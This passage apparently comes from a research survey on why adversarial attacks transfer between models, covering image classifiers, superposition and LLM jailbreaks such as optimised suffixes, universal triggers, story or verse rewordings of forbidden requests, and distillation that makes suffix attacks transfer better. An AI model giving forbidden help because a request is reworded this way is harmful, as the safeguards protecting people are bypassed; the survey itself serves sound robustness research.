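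Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A classifier trained on ordinary attacks labelled 33.2% of clean images correctly. One trained on the new attacks labelled 2.8% correctly and gave 70.8% the shifted label. The new attacks' alterations contained no useful pattern, so the second classifier had learned from what the pictures show.

Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle features: telling all-black images from all-white ones. A simple rule can solve it even if an attacker changes every pixel a great deal. Nakkiran added slight noise to the pixels, gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and trained a classifier until it had memorised nearly all of them. A change about one-hundredth the size of what the simple rule can withstand then flipped the classifier's answer on almost every test image. The classifier had been robust early in training, before it memorised the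 wrong labels, so its weakness came from overfitting.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, or that the data is the only cause. They also saw the result as support for their theory. A new classifier had learned nothing useful from attacks designed not to transfer, as we would expect if transfer depends on shared features. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of learning and transfer, the new point fell on the existing trend.

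Ilyas and colleagues have a weaker answer to Nakkiran's complaint that their definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, we can construct a function that has the same values on real images but changes sharply when an image is altered slightly. That function counts as a non-robust feature, so every dataset has such features, and we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the definition alone. They acknowledged a similar problem in their original paper, but rely on the relabelling experiment to rule it out in practice, since a classifier could not learn to recognise clean images from flips in a meaningless part of a function.

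Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of attack are by attacking one classifier and checking the effect on four others that differed only in their random starting point. If the four responded as though the image now belonged to another class, the attack had changed a shared feature. If they barely responded, it had exploited a flaw in the first classifier, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. When the permitted change to the image was very small, a sizable share of successful attacks exploited bugs. Above a certain size, most changed shared features.

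Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images, 86% of those made specifically not to transfer went back to their correct label, while 95% of those from ordinary attacks kept the wrong one. This is useful independent evidence, because the researchers otherwise identify shared features by whether an attack affects the other classifiers, which assumes that features cause transfer and so cannot by itself prove that they do.

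### Why the way of training matters

Ilyas and colleagues studied classifiers that learn from labelled images. If brittle features are real information about the images, other ways of training should be able to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, which teaches a model to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same image;
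- masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing patches;
- diffusion, which teaches it to remove noise.

They used each method to train models on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then used labels to train a simple classifier on top. To compare methods, they divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score of any method was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. A score of 0.307 is still better than guessing among ten classes, but non-robust features were far less useful when the models were trained without labels. The original study, which used only labelled training, had found the two kinds almost equally useful.

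Transfer followed the same pattern. Attacks transferred easily between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of training. This changes the original theory, because two models can learn from the same images and still have different weaknesses if they learn to do different things with them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes "spurious shortcuts" as the prevailing view of non-robust features.

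Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, question the sharp distinction between features that people can see and features they can't. A non-robust feature might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, a small detail that people can also see. To test this, they trained a classifier on altered images with random labels, so that it relied on non-robust features, and tested it on images rewritten to keep only robust ones. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifier should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. It scored 21% to 23%.

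The kind of leakage Goh described could have raised those scores. In a stricter version using the fixed rule, accuracy was only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but 22% to 24% on a nine-class set of photographs, where random guessing would score 11%. The evidence that brittle and visible features are entangled is weak for CIFAR-10 and more convincing for the photographs.

Springer and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better if the attacker makes them on a slightly robust classifier. The gain was small when any wrong answer counted as a success, but large when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, which attacks made on ordinary classifiers rarely achieved on other models. Their explanation is that many details in an image are interchangeable, so one ordinary classifier might rely on the nose and another on the ears. A little adversarial training discourages reliance on the most fragile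 details and leaves features that more classifiers share. The attacks that transfer best may therefore exploit features closer to what people see.

In these experiments, the advantage shrank as the source classifier became more robust, so more robustness does not always mean more transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but more strongly among adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. Among those adversarially trained classifiers, a simple attack worked about as well as one designed to transfer. Training models to resist attacks can therefore make their remaining weaknesses more alike.

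### The explanation from superposition

The theory of non-robust features describes what a classifier learns from the data, but not how the classifier stores it. A newer explanation starts from the limit on how many features a layer can keep fully separate. A feature here is something the network encodes about an image, such as evidence for a class, and we can think of it as a direction in the space of a layer's possible representations. A layer with 100 numbers has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This usually works because an ordinary image activates only a few features at once.

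The cost is interference. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the network's reading of feature j is:

reading of j = a_j + sum over all other features i of a_i × (v_i · v_j)

The term v_i · v_j measures how much two directions overlap, and is zero if they are at right angles. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who raises each of those 50 by 0.1 raises the reading of j by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the image contains no more of feature j. This could explain why the added patterns, which combine small amounts of many unrelated features, look like noise to people.

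Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether this could also explain transfer. They trained tiny networks with fewer dimensions than classes on an artificial task, then checked whether attacks made on one network worked on others that had started from different random settings. They varied only how the inputs were correlated.

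| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Inputs correlated in pairs | 33% |
| A pattern of correlations linking all the classes | 98% |

Correlations matter because features that often occur together interfere least if their directions don't overlap. The more correlations there are, the fewer good arrangements remain, and separately trained networks end up with the same one. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

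The evidence from realistic classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer near the end, then tested whether the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack affected classes other than the true one and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that other causes exist. The transfer rates come only from the artificial task.

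Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made a network easier to attack and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the final layers as clean images did. But nobody could directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

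Superposition and non-robust features are partly compatible explanations. In the non-robust features theory, a feature is brittle because of the pattern it measures and the changes an attacker may make. With superposition, the same feature could be robust in a network where it has its own direction and brittle in one where it overlaps with others. In both theories, though, attacks transfer between networks ultimately because of the data. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result and interpret it as evidence that attacks contain overlapping mixtures of useful features.

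Superposition also helps explain why, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on an image's pixels transferred between classifiers, while attacks that directly altered the numbers inside one classifier mostly did not. Two networks can have the same arrangement of features, but with one arrangement rotated relative to the other. Stevinson and colleagues prove that, in their simple networks, such a rotation leaves the best attack on the input unchanged. But a change made inside one network would point in the wrong direction in the other.

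### What the explanation predicts

If shared data causes shared weaknesses, attacks should transfer well between models trained on similar data, even if their architectures differ, and less well between models trained on different data. For language models, the shared data would be text. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) similarly argues that models trained well on the same data represent the same underlying distribution, but expects similar architectures to increase transfer further. Li and colleagues' results add the condition that the models must also learn in similar ways.

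Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated these influences in programs that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. They then attacked each detector and tested the resulting images on all the others. For each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with otherwise matched pairs that did not.

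Sharing any of these properties increased transfer, but which mattered most depended on the attack. With an attack called AutoAttack, sharing an architecture raised the success rate most, by 22 percentage points. The other attack optimised each change to survive small rotations, shifts and added noise. With that attack, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19, both more than shared architecture. The prediction about data therefore holds, but architecture can matter just as much.

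Even when attacks rarely transfer on average, an attacker who can choose among source detectors can also succeed often. An attack made on one detector fooled another 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with the other method. Mamede and colleagues then let the attacker choose among source detectors, excluding any that had the target's architecture or had been trained on all of the target's manipulated training images. For 64% of images, at least one of the available attacks succeeded. The detectors still had much in common, including their task and often their pretraining, so this does not show that attacks transfer between unrelated models.

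## Does that explanation fit attacks written in ordinary language?

The theory of non-robust features depends on a limit to how far an attacker may change each pixel. Text has no such limit. An attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can only change a word by swapping it for another, and readers can see almost any swap. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add that a jailbreak may alter a prompt in any way, because no wording should unlock a forbidden answer. The theory fits some unreadable strings fairly well, but to cover a story or a poem, it needs a new rule for which changes an attacker may make.

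### Words that exposed shortcuts in the data

The closest thing in text to an adversarial image is a word or string that has no bearing on the task but changes a model's answer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short triggers that would cause the same mistake on any input. One of their tasks used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

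Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut three models' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The three included a model that the search had not used. "Nobody" might change what a sentence means, but "championship" worked almost as well, cutting every model's accuracy to less than 1%.

Wallace and colleagues traced this to the training data. They ranked words by how much more often each one appears with a label than it would by chance, and "nobody" came first for contradictions. They then skipped the search and added words from the top of the ranking. Adding "tv" cut one model's accuracy to 1.45%.

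This fits the theory well. The word helps to predict the label in the dataset, an attacker can insert it anywhere, and separately trained models learn to rely on it. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but people can read this word, so a feature in text can be brittle and still comprehensible.

Shortcuts explained the attacks less well in a second task, where models answered questions about a paragraph. A trigger for "who" questions made the model it was built on give the attacker's chosen answer 48% of the time, and made three other models do so 4% to 22% of the time. Triggers built from words that usually surround the right kind of answer worked barely better than inserting the attacker's answer alone.

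All of these models had been trained on the same dataset as the model under attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) also tested models trained on different data, using triggers designed to look like natural text. Triggers made on one sentiment classifier reduced the accuracy of a classifier with a different architecture by 14% to 51%. When the two classifiers had been trained on different collections of reviews, the reduction was 18% to 34%.

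### The 2023 suffix attack and its disputed transfer

Zou and colleagues applied a similar search to chatbots. They used small open-weight models to look for a suffix that would make a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, whatever the request. They then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial models with 388 new requests.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
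|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures in the last column made the attack famous, but the attacker had four tries at each request. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers per try and counted a success if any was harmful.

Zou and colleagues suggest that non-robust features could explain the transfer, though they did not test this. They also offer a simpler reason for the high rate on GPT-3.5, which is that one of their source models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its distilled copy.

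In the study, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the suffix still worked on the source models. The later steps were probably fitting the suffix to quirks of the source models, much as some adversarial images exploit one classifier's flaws. Some suffixes were partly readable. One contained an English phrase asking the model to open its reply in roughly the way the search rewarded, so the search had partly rediscovered a natural-language attack.

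In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged the idea that such suffixes transfer reliably. They repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open-weight models, judging responses with a safety classifier instead of phrase matching. They measured each suffix's gain over the model's success rate without it. Transfer was inconsistent, and it was worst on preference-tuned models, which are trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these, versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the average gain was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models in either direction.

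Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that this search rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible. The search often failed even on the model it targeted. Suffixes made directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack's success rate there by an average of 4 percentage points, and suffixes that barely work on their source model are a poor test of transfer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a similar difficulty, as only one of 100 suffixes stood out as effective across a wide range of requests.

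In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes on each of four open-weight models to study when suffixes transfer. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama. The prompt injection competition showed the same asymmetry. Within a single model, similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one worked on the other. The suffix's effect on the model's internal tendency to refuse was a much better predictor.

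Some evidence also suggests that suffixes made on different models activate some of the same features. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's representations into simpler features, then compared which features each suffix activated most. Suffixes made on different models had an average overlap of 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. The overlap was greater within a model family than across families. This fits the shared-feature explanation, but the features that many suffixes activate may not be the ones that make them work.

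### Scrambled text that models can read

The most direct attempt to apply the image theory to text is *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), whose title echoes that of Ilyas and colleagues. It examines whether models can use information that people can hardly read in harmless text that looks like gibberish.

To make this text, Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of a sentence and inserted stray symbols. An automatic search then replaced tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that made two small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, most likely to translate the scrambled text back into the original sentence. The researchers gave the result to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about it in plain English.

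The first test used facts about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory. The five models averaged 98% with the original text, 80% with the scrambled text and 54% with text that had only been through the initial shuffle. On easy school mathematics problems, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search therefore added something that helped models that were not used in the search. Base models could also read some of the scrambled text, so this ability does not depend on safety tuning or other post-training.

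But the scrambled strings still contain many of the original words. Duan and colleagues found that models pay most attention to those words and seem to work out their order from the question. When the search had to avoid the original words, performance dropped sharply. As a further control, they kept only the most influential 70% of each mathematics problem, and accuracy was just 12% to 25%. That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because deleting words can delete numbers. In their published example, the shortened problem is missing a number needed for the answer.

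Next, they tested whether models could learn from scrambled text. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with well-written answers, and shortened and scrambled the instructions but left the answers in plain English. They tuned three base models on this set and compared their answers with those of the same models tuned on the unscrambled instructions. A language model judged which answer was better. The models tuned on scrambled text won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

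The researchers also tried replacing the instructions with random tokens or removing them. This table gives average scores on MixEval, a set of questions with known answers.

| Instructions used in tuning | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Scrambled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

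The two smaller models did almost as well with no instructions as with natural ones. They already had most of the ability from pretraining, and good answers alone brought much of it out. Only the largest model's results are strong evidence that the content of the scrambled instructions mattered. It scored nearly 12 percentage points higher with them than with empty instructions.

### How far the analogy with images goes

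The tuning experiment resembles the relabelling experiment on images, but it differs at almost every step.

| Step | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the input | Change pixels slightly, so people still see the original picture | Replace tokens throughout, so people see mostly gibberish |
| Purpose of the change | Make a classifier choose the wrong class | Help two models recover the original sentence |
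| Label for training | The wrong class | The original, correct answer |
| Model to train | A new classifier, from scratch | A base model that already knows the language |
| Test | Ordinary images with true labels | Ordinary questions and instructions |

The analogy partly holds, because separately trained models can use information that people struggle to see, and what they learn from it carries over to normal inputs. But the text experiment lacks a crucial feature of the image experiment, in which the visible content indicated one answer and the hidden pattern another, so the new classifier's accuracy showed which it had learned. In the text experiment, the surviving words and the hidden information both indicate the right answer, so accuracy can't show which one a model used. There is also no evidence that the added tokens predict anything in ordinary text, as a non-robust feature must.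 Duan and colleagues show that models are good at recovering meaning from noise, which is closer to robustness than to brittleness.

*Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that features drawn from harmless datasets can work as adversarial suffixes, and that suffixes found by attacks can contain meaningful features.

An older hypothesis also holds that strange strings carry meaning. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) suggest that a trigger's representation lies near the representations of the text it is meant to produce. They studied a trigger from Wallace and colleagues that caused GPT-2, an early language model, to write racist text. They averaged the model's final-layer representations for each sentence, compressed them to fewer dimensions and measured the distances between groups. The trigger was close to racist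 sentences, including ones not used to create it, and further from positive sentences about the same racial groups.

If this is right, a trigger is a garbled paraphrase, and it transfers because other models recover a similar meaning from it. The evidence is thin, though, because the main result rests on four variants of one trigger, and compressing representations can distort the distances between them. Two more triggers, meant to promote a flat Earth and opposition to vaccines, also lay near sentences expressing the opposite view, so their position seems to reflect the topic more than the harmful message. They also did not reliably produce the intended text.

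### Replacing small changes with rewordings

For readable attacks, we can replace the limit on pixel changes with a limit on changes in meaning. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021). They count an altered text x′ as an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and its distance from the original x is below a threshold. The distance can be any measure that is small when two inputs are equivalent. For text, they required the words to be similar in meaning to the original's and the whole passage to be about as probable as the original.

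Replacing about 10% of the words in restaurant and shop reviews reduced one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 33%, while random replacements had almost no effect. People still classified the altered texts about as well as the originals. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported a similar result with synonyms. Volunteers' judgements of the altered reviews matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. So text classifiers do rely on cues that can change while the meaning stays the same.

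These attacks did not transfer well. Those that cut the first classifier's accuracy by 62 percentage points cut the accuracy of three others by only 4 to 9 points. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute the attacks partly to chance. Suppose 10,000 words have no real link to a review's rating, and each appears ten times in a set of reviews, half of which are positive. About 550 of the words will still appear at least eight times in positive reviews. A classifier that learns these chance associations will be vulnerable to attacks that exploit them, and others trained on the same reviews may be too, but a classifier trained on new reviews would learn different ones. Only regularities that recur in new data can explain why attacks transfer between models from companies that use different training sets.

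Combining this approach with the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues gives a version for refusals. Let y be +1 for a request that the model should refuse and −1 for one it should answer, and let R(x) be all the rewordings of x that make the same request. The test for a useful feature stays the same, but a feature f is now robustly useful if

E[min over x′ in R(x) of y · f(x′)] > 0

A refusal cue is non-robust if it is useful but fails this stricter test.

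Suppose a model is trained never to explain conjuring tricks. In its safety tuning, 95% of the forbidden requests ask outright how to do a trick, but only 5% of the permitted ones do. Using the outright question as the only cue for refusal would be correct 95% of the time, so training does little to make the model use any other feature. If a user instead asks for a story in which a retired magician teaches an apprentice the trick, the request contains no outright question, but a full answer would reveal the same secret. For forbidden requests rewritten this way, the cue's average agreement with the label drops from 0.9 to −1. A more robust feature, such as whether a full answer would reveal the method, would be the same in both versions.

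The story itself is a robust feature, since any reader can see it and small changes of wording don't remove it. The simulation attacks in the second Gray Swan competition, for example, worked in dozens of slightly different versions. Unlike an adversarial image, which contains a brittle pattern that people can't see, a story makes a large, obvious change that happens to remove a brittle cue for refusal.

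### What the wider definition explains

This account explains how a model can understand a request well enough to answer it and still fail to refuse, because refusal relies partly on features that don't survive rewording, while understanding relies on features that do. Consistent with this, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports that internal signs of harmful content stay strong even when a jailbreak succeeds. The account would also explain why people can invent attacks without access to a model's internals, and why a change as simple as putting a request into verse or the past tense can be enough to avoid a refusal. It predicts that attacks will transfer between different companies' models when their tuning data contain the same cues.

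It may also help explain why training on known attacks can fail to protect against new ones. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, the researchers added 1,000 altered reviews to a classifier's training set. The classifier learned to label those reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. A sentence has so many rewordings that a model can memorise a sample of them without learning what they have in common.

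A possible rival explanation is that the model never learned to treat an outright question as a sign of danger, and its safety tuning contained no stories or poems. Harmless requests could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model learned to treat a particular wording as a sign of danger, adding that wording to a harmless request should make refusal more likely, but it should make little difference if the only problem is a gap in the training examples.

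### The danger of a definition that is always true

A wider definition also makes it easier to explain any result after the fact. If R(x) contains every text that elicits the same forbidden answer, then every successful jailbreak shows that refusal depended on some non-robust cue. That only restates that the model refused one version and answered another. It doesn't identify the cue or show whether two models share it.

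The boundary of R(x) is also hard to draw. Anyone can check whether a pixel has changed by more than a fixed amount, but people may disagree about whether a story about a magician makes the same request as a direct question. One option is to say that two prompts make the same request if a full answer to either would give the same forbidden help. That is easier to judge, but R(x) would then include almost any successful attack.

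Nakkiran's objection to the original theory applies here too. For any robust sign of a harmful request, we can construct a function that agrees with it on ordinary prose and gives the opposite result on verse. This function meets the definition of a non-robust feature whether or not any model uses it. For images, Ilyas and colleagues relied on the relabelling experiment to answer this objection.

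### What a relabelling experiment for text would look like

No one appears to have published a direct text version of that experiment. A text version could use models that output only "refuse" or "answer", so nobody would have to generate harmful text.

1. Tune a model to make the right choice on ordinary harmful and harmless requests.
2. Reword each request until the model changes its choice, keeping only rewordings that people agree make the same request.
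3. Label each reworded request with the model's new, wrong choice.
4. Train a second model on these examples alone.
5. Test it on ordinary requests with the correct labels.

A person would judge every training label to be wrong. If the second model learned from the meaning of the requests, it would refuse the harmless ones and answer the harmful ones, scoring below 50%. If it learned from the wording, and the same cues are useful in ordinary requests, it would score above 50%. A control model trained on random rewordings with the same wrong labels should score below 50%.

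The second model would need a different pretraining run, and preferably different pretraining text, to show that the cues are not specific to one base model. Pretraining would also give it a good grasp of meaning before the experiment, unlike the image classifiers, which were trained from scratch. That would make the reversed rule easy to learn, so a low score would not rule out useful cues in the wording, though a high score would be strong evidence for them. Researchers could repeat the experiment with several second models and check whether those that learned most from the reworded requests were also the most vulnerable to the first model's attacks.

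## Do attacks transfer because models represent text in similar ways?

Models may share a weakness because of wording cues in their tuning data, or because they represent text internally in similar ways. If two models do the latter, a harmful request told as a story may be represented close to harmless requests in both, and both may answer it. This could happen even if the models had not seen the same safety examples.

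### The convergence hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, even when they have different purposes and learn from different data. The name refers to Plato, who held that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. Pictures and sentences are records of the same world, so a network that becomes good enough at handling either should end up with a model of that world.

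Huh and colleagues expected this for three reasons. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if one exists, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Their best-known evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. They gave captions to the language models and the matching pictures to the image models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

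The main challenge to the hypothesis is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which argues that a network's size can inflate similarity scores. The paper corrects for this by comparing each score with what the same networks get when the items are randomly mismatched. After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. The best-supported version of the hypothesis is therefore about neighbours, and research on jailbreaks has used a neighbour-based measure.

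### How to measure whether two models agree

We can compare how two models represent text by checking which texts each model places close together. Comparing their representations number by number is pointless, because the lists of numbers may have different lengths and the tenth number in one model has no connection with the tenth in another.

The nearest-neighbour overlap score does this with one set of prompts for both models. For each prompt, we find the k other prompts whose representations lie closest to it in the first model, and call each of these a link. We then do the same in the second model. The score is

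overlap = links that both models have / links that at least one model has

Suppose there are four prompts and k = 1.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | Recipe for soup | Poem about bread |
| Recipe for soup | Recipe for bread | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about bread | Poem about the sea | Recipe for bread |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

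Model A sorts the prompts by form, while model B gives more weight to the subject. Their links match in the second and fourth rows. The two models have six distinct links in total and share two of them, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. This is lower than the share of neighbours in common, one half, because each disagreement adds two links to the denominator.

Only the identity of the neighbours matters. Rotating all of a model's representations together, or doubling every distance, leaves the score unchanged.

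### Twenty models and 10,329 attacks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether this score predicts transfer, using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They presented the work at a 2026 conference as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

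To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. They then compared each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours between models. Two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005. Scores rarely exceeded 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours in 100.

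The score is based on harmless instructions, so it doesn't simply measure whether two models refuse the same requests. The choice of layer is more questionable, because Angell and colleagues picked the depth at which similarity best predicted transfer. This probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

The attacks applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to StrongREJECT's 313 requests. They include personas, persuasive rewordings, adversarial suffixes and encodings. Each model answered each of the 10,329 prompts ten times, making more than two million answers in all, and StrongREJECT's judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated two figures for each prompt on each model:

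strength = average of the ten scores

success = highest of the ten scores

If a model refuses nine times and then gives an answer that scores 0.9, the attack has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so researchers who collect only one answer per prompt can badly misjudge an attack.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether it succeeds on the other (the target). They counted an attack as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5. They measured prediction with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and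 1 is perfect prediction.

For example, suppose two attacks succeed on the target, and their strengths on the source are 0.8 and 0.3. Three others fail on the target, and their strengths on the source are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The successful attack is stronger in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Unlike a plain transfer rate, AUROC stays at 0.5 for two unrelated models even if both break often. But if some kinds of jailbreak work on every model and others on none, every pair of models will have a high AUROC, however different the two models are. The researchers also averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides the asymmetry between robust and weak models that Ball and colleagues and the second Gray Swan competition found.

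No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. We would expect high AUROCs for dissimilar pairs if some attacks are strong on almost any model. These high values also mean that attacks can transfer well between models that score low on this similarity measure.

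The closer fit for large models is based on little data. Only six of the 20 models have 14 billion parameters or more, so they form 15 pairs, compared with 190 for the full set. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases, and two more are from the Qwen 2.5 family.

Family relationships between models make the correlation between similar representations and attack transfer hard to interpret. Angell reported that models from the same family tend to have more similar representations, possibly because developers train them on the same data or distil one from another. Related models have probably also had similar safety tuning. If attacks transfer better within a family, any of these could be the reason.

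An audience member at Angell's talk raised a more basic objection. A Llama model just before its refusal training and the same model just after would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way, yet only the second would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample, but argued that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass, so a correlation is more impressive. All 20 models in the study had been through safety tuning, so it included no such pair. At best, the study shows that similarity on harmless text predicts transfer between models that have already learned to refuse.

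### What happens when one model learns from another

To test whether similarity between models causes attacks to transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more alike and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training a model from another company to imitate the target model.

1. They collected the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions.
2. They collected the student's own refusals of about 500 harmful requests, ten for each request.
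3. They trained the student on both sets, going through them once.
4. They measured similarity and transfer as the training went on.

The refusals were needed because training on the harmless answers alone made the student stop refusing. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, the overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because they were already closely related.

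The researchers then took the attacks that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose in all three pairs, at every threshold they used to define a strong attack. Angell called the improvement a little marginal, though it was larger for the bigger models.

This measure can rise even if the student acquires no new weaknesses. The teacher does not change during the experiment, so each of the 10,329 prompts works as well on it at the end as at the beginning. The average can rise only because a different set of prompts now counts as strong on the student. Suppose 100 attacks are strong on the student and 40 of them break the teacher, so 40% transfer. If the student then learns to resist 20 of the other 60, 80 strong attacks remain. The same 40 still break the teacher, so the transfer rate rises to 50%.

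Something similar happened with one well-known persona attack. Its strength on Qwen 2.5 7B was almost 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B refused it in the example Angell showed. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to it. Someone at the talk asked whether the resistance came from Llama or whether any further training would have had the same effect. Angell said the team probably didn't have enough evidence to tell. One way to find out would be to train Qwen on a different model's harmless answers, with the same refusals mixed in.

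A second test is more convincing. The researchers ran an automatic search for adversarial suffixes on each student, before and after distillation, and tried the suffixes on the teacher. The two searches produce different attacks, so the teacher's results can change. Suffixes made on the distilled student transferred better in every comparison. According to Angell, the relative gain grew with model size, from marginal for the smallest models to almost 50% and then higher. This is good evidence that training a student on a target's harmless answers helps an attacker. But the test covers only three pairs of models and one type of attack, which people can't read.

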